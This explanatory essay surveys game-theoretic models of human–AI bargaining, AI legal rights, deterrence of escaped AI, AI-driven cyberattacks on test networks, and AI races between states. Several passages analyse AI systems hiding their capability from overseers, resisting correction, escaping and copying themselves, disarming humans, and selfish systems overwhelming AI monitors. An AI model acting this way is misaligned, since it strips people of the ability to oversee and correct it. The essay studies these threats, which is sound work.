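An AI's dependence on humans in general may not help any particular human either. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the AI's essential supplies. The elite needs no care from the AI until θ passes 0.92, whereas everyone else already needs a lot of it when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose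 if talks fail. This assumption seems realistic, since ordinary workers are easier to replace than whoever controls the chip supply.

### How much an AI would have to care

When θ is 1 and γ is 0, the AI has no selfish reason to leave humans anything. Mohseni then asks how strongly it would have to care about them. Let α be the weight it puts on human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. For humans to stay as well off as before, α must be at least

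κx_h/(κx_h + b_H),

where b_H is human welfare before AI, or 0.63.

The formula compares what the AI gives up with what humans get. If κ is 10 and x_h is 0.2, the AI gives up 2 units of output by leaving humans their share, and humans gain 0.63 units of welfare. The AI will accept this only if 0.63α is at least 2(1 − α), which requires an α of at least about 76 percent. If κ is 100, the AI gives up 20 units for the same share, and the minimum α rises to 97 percent. α must be at least this high however the two sides bargain. If the AI had all the bargaining power, α would have to be at least 84 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second.

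The percentages depend on the units. If we scored human welfare from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the minimum at a κ of 10 would fall from 76 to 24 percent. In any fixed units, the minimum approaches 100 percent as κ grows if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that the value to the AI of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to its value to humans. A wish for ever more prime numbers might be insatiable in this sense, unlike a wish to run one town's library well. With the insatiable goal, 42 percent of the combinations required an α of 90 percent or more, but none did when Mohseni repeated the calculations with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability.

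Humans may also come to need fewer resources. If AI let them use resources a thousand times as productively, they would need only a thousandth as much, and the minimum at a κ of 100 would fall to 14 percent. But an AI that did not care about humans would still have no reason to leave them even that much.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is more hopeful in a 2024 essay that Mohseni discusses. He argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them, and that one with a bounded goal could satisfy them using few resources. Mohseni agrees up to a point. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, they stay as well off as before, even with no leverage. Losing the AI's need for them therefore makes humans worse off only if the AI also wants something they have. Even then it needn't fight them, because it could outbid them for land and energy.

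People may also want more than consumption. If they value being able to correct the AI, it must put enough weight on human welfare to accept correction, even if its own goal is bounded. Better oversight gives the AI more reason to resist, so this weight must be higher. Suppose half of human welfare depends on this control and the AI fully achieves its goal whenever people leave it alone. Then α, the share of weight the AI puts on human welfare rather than its own goal, must be at least 17 percent if people with full control would correct it one time in ten, and at least 64 percent if they would correct it nine times in ten.

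AI systems that care about humans also have to survive competition with systems that don't. Mohseni assumes that systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so a system that leaves humans 20 percent is at a disadvantage against one that leaves them nothing. Monitors can remove this disadvantage by catching half the selfish systems and confiscating half of what those systems hold. Selfish systems then lose 25 percent on average, more than the 20 percent that caring systems give up, and die out. If monitors confiscate only 30 percent from those they catch, the average loss is 15 percent and selfish systems spread.

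When the monitors are AI systems from the population they watch, the first arrangement works only while selfish systems make up less than a fifth of that population. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain and the selfish systems take over. Developers could prevent this by choosing which models to copy, but the result is still a good reason to use monitors from outside the population.

### Why a stronger party may not keep its promises

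Humans have more leverage over AI now than they are likely to have later, so they might try to secure a lasting promise now. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have studied why such promises fail between states. A state whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep the current terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. Salib and Goldstein cite the Peloponnesian War as an example, which the historian Thucydides blamed on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

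Suppose humans and AI now produce 100 units, of which humans get 60. If humans let AI develop further, the total will be 1,000. The AI could then give humans 200 and keep 800, leaving both much better off. But by then it would also be strong enough to limit them to 30. Humans who foresee this will stop the development and keep their 60, and the AI will keep its 40. Both sides miss out on a large gain because the AI couldn't bind itself to give humans 200.

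Mohseni proves that in a two-period model, if the AI can commit to its later terms, humans never halt development when both sides could gain from continuing. Enough alignment also prevents these wasteful halts, but a moderate amount can make them more common. A moderately aligned AI gives humans an excellent deal while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow strong. In one example, Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of cases with no alignment and in 86 percent with alignment (α) at 80 percent. The wasteful halts stopped only once α passed about 99.5 percent.

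A contract not to attack would not solve the problem. As Salib and Goldstein point out, if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left and nobody to sue. Any other arrangement would have to bind an AI that might later outwit the people enforcing the terms. Those terms also depend on who is stronger when the parties write them, so Mohseni recommends building such arrangements while humans can still halt the transition. To use that power well, humans have to know how capable the AI is, but the AI has reason to hide its capability if it expects them to halt the transition.

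### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose replacing one huge promise with many small ones. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. At present, an AI company can delete a misaligned system or take anything it earns, so the system has little to gain from cooperating, and humans fear what it may do to avoid deletion.

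In a game between humans and an AI without contract rights, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. Contracts would also let them trade. Humans might supply computing power in return for a new vaccine, for example. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

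The argument depends on the AI being patient, because more trades can't always make up for discounting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and state that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total never passes 3,000, however long trade continues. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the reduction is less than 0.06 percent per trade. An AI that made thousands of trades a day could easily be that patient, but one that expected developers to replace it next month might not be.

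A more serious problem is that Salib and Goldstein give an attacker a total payoff of 5,000, no matter how long it traded first. A real system could trade for years, keep the profits and then attack. Peace therefore depends at every moment on whether future trade is worth more to the AI than an attack. Mohseni observes that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI stops depending on humans. Rights can support trade only while humans have something to sell that the AI wants.

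Trust also matters, because trading is the better choice only if the other side is likely enough to trade too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a party should trade only if it sees at least an even chance that the other won't attack. At 10,000, a one in six chance is enough. Legal rights could build trust even if they changed nothing else, since they would be a visible sign that humans mean to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would be less credible by itself, because it benefits the AI only at human expense and humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

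Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade can help groups who distrust each other, but we can learn little from it about what happens when one group can do everything the other does at lower cost.

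Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses, but they expect rights to help with moderately powerful systems, for which war would be risky. An AI that owns property also has something to lose, so courts can fine it for smaller offences. Because it gains more from complying, it would need a higher chance of success before attacking. A moderately powerful system could use its wealth to become overwhelmingly powerful, so they would deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private.

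Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights are still worth the risk, because without them a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway. This claim is too strong, since many systems would comply because their chance of winning was small. Giving those systems rights would give them money without preventing a war. They reply that a system that needed only money to become dangerous could get it illegally. Perhaps it could, but having a bank account would make that much easier.

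*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal freedoms for a somewhat different reason. A misaligned system that can pursue its goals openly within the law has less need to deceive people or escape. The paper presents these freedoms as an alternative to the tight control that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advocates. Greater openness would help developers, who can deal more easily with aims they know about. However, an AI that expected to stop needing humans could accept the freedoms and still wait for a chance to take more.

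Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live on income from their property if everyone accepted the same laws, whatever AI systems valued. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, human safety depends on whether that AI cares about people.

### Deterring an AI that nobody controls

Once the AI no longer needs humans, their only remaining leverage is the harm they can do to it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence through such threats might make no sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military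 force may stop working once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

The point about incentives assumes little about what the AI wants. An AI that wants to find prime numbers does not fear prison, but it will find fewer primes if people destroy its chips, and any strategic agent will take that into account. In Mohseni's model, a high enough γ makes the AI leave humans what they need even if it cares only about its own goal.

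The point about copying and energy is stronger, because it amounts to claiming that γ will be close to zero. Suppose the AI is fully independent and humans could destroy equipment that accounts for 30 units of its output. If the AI could produce 100 units in total, γ is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 that humans need. If it could produce 1,000, the same threat gives a γ of only 0.03. To avoid that loss, the AI would accept leaving humans up to 3 percent of resources, which provides only about a fifth of their former welfare.

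Humans would do better with a threat whose harm to the AI grew with its capability. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans lost control. An off-switch with a 30 percent chance of permanently stopping the AI would reduce its expected output by 30 percent at any level of capability, so γ would stay at 0.3 as long as the switch remained that reliable.

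A switch that can destroy the sites where an AI runs remains a threat even if the AI copies itself to many sites. If the AI spread its work evenly over ten sites and the switch had a 30 percent chance of destroying each one, the AI would still expect to lose 30 percent of its output. But if the surviving sites could rebuild the others within a month, it would lose only part of a month's work. The value of the threat thus depends on how fast the AI can replace what people destroy, which depends largely on whether it still needs people to make chips. People's two sources of leverage, the AI's dependence on them and their threat to harm it, are therefore likely to weaken together.

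An AI restrained only by a threat would be better off without the people making it, as Mohseni notes, so it has a reason to try to disarm them. An AI that depends on people for its chips has no such reason to get rid of its suppliers. Threats are therefore a weaker basis for lasting peace than mutual need, even when γ is large enough in theory.

Generous and colleagues recommend studying rogue AI on an isolated machine and preparing dedicated teams and resources in case a malicious system escapes human control. They also warn against training AI systems on the methods defenders use to detect them. If these measures helped people find and shut down an escaped system's copies, they would raise γ, and an AI that knew this would have more reason not to escape. Deterrence has little effect on a system that can rebuild faster than people can destroy it, but it could still work against one that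 depends on chip factories run by people.

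## Software attack and defence at greater speed and scale

An AI system without aims of its own can still be dangerous if people use it to attack others. Their targets include the ordinary computer networks of companies and ministries. The people who run these networks know their software has flaws, but they conclude that they are safe enough because good practice stops most attacks. Good practice includes installing updates promptly, protecting accounts with more than a password, keeping backups and watching for intruders.

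The inference depends on attackers being few, slow and costly. When attackers could try only a small share of possible targets, a company could forget about an old server for years without anyone breaking in through it. Attackers who had to pay skilled people for days of work also had reason to choose rich or careless victims, so a small company that took basic precautions was rarely worth attacking.

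The record mostly supports this reasoning. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, a report on the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Attackers exploited an application open to the internet, sent a deceptive message, misused a valid account or got in through a remote-access service. Defenders already know precautions against all four.

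For several years AI did little to change this. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that researchers who studied criminal forums from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the end of 2025 found that chatbots sold for crime had made little impact. Many forum members tried ordinary AI coding tools, but most lacked the basic skills to use them effectively for crime. An agent that does the hacking itself weakens this barrier because its user needs much less skill.

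### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Speed alone can change the outcome, even if every attack uses an old method. Suppose people discover λ flaws a week in an organisation's software, and its staff can fix up to μ a week. In the standard textbook queue, flaws turn up at random, one team fixes them in order, and repair times vary at random. The average number of unfixed flaws is then

λ/(μ − λ).

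With invented numbers and a team that can fix 100 flaws a week, the queue behaves like this:

| Flaws found per week | Average backlog | Average time until fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3.4 hours |
| 90 | 9 | 17 hours |
| 99 | 99 | 1 week |
| 110 | grows by 10 a week | keeps growing |

When discoveries rise by a tenth, from 90 to 99, the average backlog grows elevenfold. If discoveries reach 110, the backlog keeps growing. After a year the organisation would have about 520 unfixed flaws, and a new one would wait more than five weeks for a fix.

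If the organisation can afford a team that fixes 120 flaws a week, the average backlog when 110 are found each week falls to 11, so the change is one of degree. For a system that nobody can update, the change is one of kind, because flaws pile up however slowly people find them. The British government estimates that about 28 percent of its systems are old "legacy" technology, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, though staff can still update some of them.

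Attackers can also get faster at turning a known flaw into a working attack. With 90 discoveries a week and a team that can fix 100, the chance that a flaw is still open after t weeks is e⁻¹⁰ᵗ. An attacker who needs a week to write the attack will find one flaw in 22,000 still open. One who needs a day will find 24 percent open, and one who needs an hour will find 94 percent open. To bring that last figure down to 24 percent, the team would need the capacity to fix 330 flaws a week. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

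The model leaves out several things that help defenders. Defenders look for flaws too, and a flaw that only they know about does no harm while it waits to be fixed. Attackers also ignore many flaws. If they would use only 5 of the 110 found each week, and staff could recognise those 5 and fix them first, these flaws would wait less than two hours on average, even as the total backlog grew. But fixing the dangerous flaws first helps less when attacks become easier. If attackers could use 95 of the 110, the urgent queue alone would hold 19 flaws on average.

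Discoveries of software flaws have risen sharply. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. Horne credited AI with helping people to find flaws and to fix them faster. This helps software developers clear their backlogs, but everyone who runs the software then has to install each fix, and they can build up a backlog of their own. Until they install a fix, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

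### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI, the British institute that ran the July 2026 exercise, also tests how well AI agents attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack took 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a skilled professional 20 hours.

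AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike its predecessor it has no planted way in. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

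*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on December 1 that both models had solved AISI's Zero Energy network. Each model started without login credentials and had to recover the scrambled password of the research zone's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

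GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The test is therefore much stronger evidence of what a capable agent can do inside an unmonitored network than of its ability to break in.

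The missing security team matters a lot because a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice the attacker and cut it off. However, AISI describes its results as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them.

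The price may matter more to a small company than the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an attempt to break into a small firm succeeds one time in ten and earns a criminal $20,000 when it does. Each attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so a criminal who spent $5,000 on skilled labour would lose money. At $168, an attempt would be profitable even if it succeeded only one time in a hundred. A real criminal would have other costs, such as getting access to a model without safeguards and turning stolen data into money. Even so, small firms that relied on not being worth attacking would need to check whether that was still true.

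### Attacks on real networks

Criminals have so far used weaker tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that use agentic offensive frameworks. These are programs that let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, study the results and try again. Security professionals designed them to test their own defences, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that the frameworks are faster and more thorough than human attackers without them, and cheap to run at scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one security firm counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks.

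Japan's privacy regulator also received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times higher than in the spring. Nippon.com reports suspicions that AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the count doesn't show how many. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports.

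Single cases are also hard to interpret, because attackers have been breaking into ministries without AI for decades. In late November an attack disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out that the government has not identified the tools or methods.

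The frameworks make a lot of noise, which defenders can exploit. The NCSC suggests, among other things, planting tripwires, such as fake passwords, where no legitimate user would go. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are decoys. A human intruder who opens 100 files at random has about a 35 percent chance of missing every decoy, but an agent that opens every file is certain to hit one. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. An agent that can recognise a staged test might also learn to recognise a decoy.

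### The NCSC's two statements

On November 24 the NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, Horne had said that the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. A week after the November post, the agency responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Haigh wrote that the cyber world had changed fundamentally in a year, according to a Romanian news report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

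Both posts can be true, although their titles seem to conflict, because they are about different attackers. In November the NCSC described what criminals had done with cheap models. In December Haigh responded to what the strongest models could do in a laboratory with their safeguards off. He expects open models to match those abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open models lag the best ones by four to six months. His post is therefore partly a warning about the tools that criminals will have next year.

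Horne's point about methods also leaves open whether the old reasoning still holds. That reasoning relied on attackers being scarce, and they can become common without any new method. Suppose a company leaves a secret key exposed for 30 days. If somebody looks in the right place once every ten years on average, the chance of discovery is about 0.8 percent. If an agent looks every day, discovery is practically certain. The company's mistake and the attacker's method are the same in both cases, but only in the first could the company reasonably expect the key to go unnoticed.

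The evidence conflicts somewhat on how far good practice protects people. AISI built Zero Energy with help from a security company, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said it might be more secure than many real networks, yet both Astra models got through it every time they finished a run. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The NCSC's November claim is consistent with this result if good practice includes fast detection and response, which the test left out. In that case, a company that has locked down its systems but has nobody monitoring them at night has much less reason to rely on the claim.

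Haigh concedes that his advice is more urgent but not new. If he is right that the old measures are enough when organisations apply them faster, most organisations face a change in degree. The exception is an organisation with a system open to the internet that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. It can no longer assume that attackers will overlook that system, and patching other systems faster does not change this. Haigh advises replacing such a system or taking it offline, and assuming until then that attackers may already be inside. He also tells organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

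In 2025 the agency predicted that until 2027 AI would mostly improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The real attacks of autumn 2026 fit this forecast, but the original research that the Astra models did inside Zero Energy suggests that it may not hold for much longer.

### Whether defenders can catch up

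AI can also find flaws for defenders to fix. In a pilot, an NCSC project that searches government code with frontier AI found hundreds of potential problems. But David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote the November post, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view. They expect AI to favour attackers at first but think it could later favour defenders if people invest and coordinate, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. Paul England, a co-author, speaks of "two regimes" and says the main task is to shorten the interval between them.

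A calculation shows why there might be two such periods. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good AI that finds each flaw with probability x. If the two sides search independently and defenders fix everything they find, attackers will know of 100x(1 − x) unfixed flaws on average.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders search too | Usable flaws if they don't |
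|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Attackers gain as both sides' tools improve from weak to moderate, but defenders gain as the tools approach perfection, because attackers have almost nothing left to find. Defenders do better still if both sides use the same model and it tends to find the same flaws, since developers can search their own code before they release it. An organisation that never searches for flaws only becomes worse off. This fits the NCSC's forecast of a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't.

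The calculation assumes that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them, so a repair backlog would delay the second period. But the backlog may be temporary. In the earlier example with 110 discoveries a week, suppose 60 are old flaws from a stock of 3,120 and 50 come from new code. The old flaws run out after a year, and the team can then clear its 520 unfixed flaws in about ten weeks. However, a stronger model may find old flaws that its predecessor missed, and programmers who use AI may write new code faster than anyone checks it. The second period could therefore start late, or end when the next model is released.

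Nadya Bliss, another co-author, argues that companies will keep prioritising new capabilities over security unless they have an incentive not to. The National Academies' publication describes limiting access to the best models as a way to gain time, and predicts that long-term security will depend more on resilient systems as those capabilities spread. If open models are only four to six months behind, such limits don't gain much time.

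Some security experts think fears about AI hacking are exaggerated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to build a network of hijacked machines that could take over the entire internet. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the network would break in, survive or escape the police. Others in the article argue that companies can largely control the danger with established methods, such as limiting what agents may do and monitoring them.

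The article makes a good case against a takeover of the whole internet, which would require attackers to beat the best defenders as well as the worst, but ordinary break-ins could still rise sharply. It also quotes Matt Tait, a former specialist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, who points out that the strongest models need what are in effect supercomputers. This makes it hard for such a model to escape and run elsewhere, but it doesn't stop criminals from renting access to one or running a smaller open model. The article appeared in September, before the Zero Energy results and most of the autumn's attacks.

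### What AI has done to ciphers

A flaw in a cipher raises different problems, because nobody can replace a widely used cipher quickly. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

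Halving a key's strength in bits, so that breaking a cipher takes 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, helps an attacker as much as a computer 18 billion billion times faster. The change is still one of degree if a larger key can make up the loss, as it can against a faster key search. But the loss can be a good reason to drop a candidate if the larger version would be slower or bulkier than its rivals.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which seemed to show that an opponent was unlikely to find a serious attack. That conclusion follows only if opponents can't search much better than the reviewers did. Once a model can find in 60 hours what experts missed in two years, a clean record from human review alone no longer supports that conclusion. Reviewers can make a clean record meaningful again by searching with the best models themselves, as long as no opponent has a better one. This worked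 for HAWK, because Anthropic found the attack before anyone had deployed the system.

The attack that lowered Anthropic's confidence in two of the new US standards appeared on November 30 in one of four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of systems that includes HAWK and both standards. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are machine-checked. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes the attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

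Such an attack would fall between a faster key search and Shor's algorithm. Suppose that breaking a key of size n takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps. That is 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a size of 1,024 and 2¹²¹ for 2,048. This doubling makes the attacker's work about two million times greater, while the owner's might grow only four to eight times. Longer keys would still help, but each doubling would help far less than it does against exponential search, and some users might not have enough computing power for the necessary size. Whether the attack changed the problem in degree or in kind would depend on how much computation the user could spare.

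A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break either US standard, ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. NIST, which publishes the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

That week the US National Security Agency also warned of a threat to some cryptographic systems in use. British officials say this threat is separate from the lattice results. Horne said the warning reinforced the NCSC's existing advice that organisations with valuable data or critical systems should complete the most important changes by January 1, 2031. The discoveries behind the warning are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether longer keys would be enough or the affected systems must be replaced.

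## Deterrence between states that race for advanced AI

Since 1945 the great powers have relied largely on fear of retaliation to prevent catastrophic attacks on one another. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb the worst possible surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Its leaders infer that no sane rival will strike first. Advanced AI might make this inference unsound by helping a rival find and destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Some people now make a similar inference about the AI race itself, that no state will try to seize a decisive lead because doing so would provoke its rivals into stopping it.

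### What nuclear weapons changed

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, called them weapons for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) answered that this is true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. Otherwise, he argued, the aggressor could win the war and still suffer far more destruction than Germany had in the Second World War, so no victory would be worth it. It would make relatively little difference which side had more bombs. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces had to change from winning wars to averting them.

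The security problem changes in kind when the loser of a war can still destroy the winner's cities. A strong state could once reason that it would probably win a war and that winning would leave it better off. If the loser can still destroy its cities, winning would not leave it better off, no matter how many more bombs it builds.

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He predicted that if neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, they would stay at peace, crises would be rare, and political outcomes would depend little on who had the stronger forces. Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on the book thirty years later, finds the record mixed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments kept seeking nuclear superiority and missile defences, which the theory implies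 are pointless.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press centred their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* on this second fact. Lieber and Press (2021), summarising it for the *Statecraft Series*, accept that nuclear weapons have prevented major wars. But nuclear powers still compete for allies, territory and better weapons, as states always have. They give two reasons for this. An arsenal that will survive an attack is hard to build, and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade to do it. States that have one also fear that an enemy will later find a way to destroy it.

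In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of the book, Craig and Amadae (2021) dispute what counts as evidence. Lieber and Press point out that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory is about major war between nuclear powers, which these cases were not. They also don't accept decades of arms racing as proof that superiority was worth having, since governments can pursue a mistaken policy for that long. The American military planned throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war, but when one seemed possible, over Berlin and Cuba, American leaders made major concessions despite their massive nuclear superiority.

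The long peace is stronger evidence for nuclear deterrence if great powers would otherwise have fought often. If world wars had continued at a rate of two every thirty years, the chance of none in eighty years would be about one in 200. At a rate of one every fifty years, the chance would be about one in five. Something other than nuclear weapons may also have kept the peace.

The two camps are mostly testing different claims. Brodie and Jervis were right that a state could no longer expect to profit from all-out war with a nuclear rival. Lieber and Press have good evidence against the further claim that a state with a survivable arsenal can stop competing. Austin Long notes in Gavin's roundtable that the Soviet Union felt deeply insecure in the 1980s despite its tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. It had some reason to, because American intelligence could locate Soviet forces better than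 outside scholars knew at the time. Even so, neither side attacked. Brodie had written that a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack.

### When a first strike pays

How good that chance must be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting at all. If waiting is worth zero, a strike pays only if the prize exceeds

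(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I at 1, the smallest prize worth striking for is:

| Chance of disarming the rival | Retaliation costs 100 | Retaliation costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 90,010 |
| 50% | 102 | 10,002 |
| 90% | 12 | 1,112 |
| 99% | 2 | 102 |

Moving down the table represents an attacker getting better at finding and hitting weapons, and moving right represents worse retaliation. An attacker with an even chance of success would not attack for a prize of 50, but one with a 90 percent chance would if the loss from retaliation were only 100.

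Technology began raising π well before the current AI models. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by Lieber and Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. At those rates, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead aimed at each would have left an average of 182 intact in 1985 and 20 in 2017. Those 20 missiles could still do appalling damage. If warheads fail independently, aiming two at each silo at the 2017 rate would leave an average of two silos intact, with only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. Aiming four at each would raise that chance to 98 percent.

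The defender can respond by building more missiles or by putting them on submarines and trucks. This is expensive, but a rich state can afford it, so the problem changes only in degree. Lieber and Press expected the most powerful countries to keep up. A poorer state with a small arsenal may be unable to afford enough hidden weapons, and the problem would then change in kind for that state alone.

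### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

The competition to build AGI could be less stable than a nuclear standoff, even if nobody fires a missile. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify. Tan argues that fear of a greater disaster would not slow the two sides down, although it does deter a nuclear strike.

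Tan's race model uses the same letters with different meanings. Now π is the probability that the first AGI is aligned, and D is the damage that a misaligned one would do to both states. V is the prize, which the first state to deploy takes whole if the AGI is aligned. Deploying first is worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster appears in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

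Suppose that π is 0.5, V is 50, I is 1 and D is 100. Going first is worth −26 and coming second is worth −50, so both states rush to deploy, although each expects to lose by it and both would be better off if neither did. If D rises to 1,000, the values become −476 and −500. The gap is still 24, so the incentive to race is unchanged. Tan calls the range of prizes V for which states race despite expecting to lose the suicide region. It runs from 2 to 102 when D is 100, and from 2 to 1,002 when D is 1,000.

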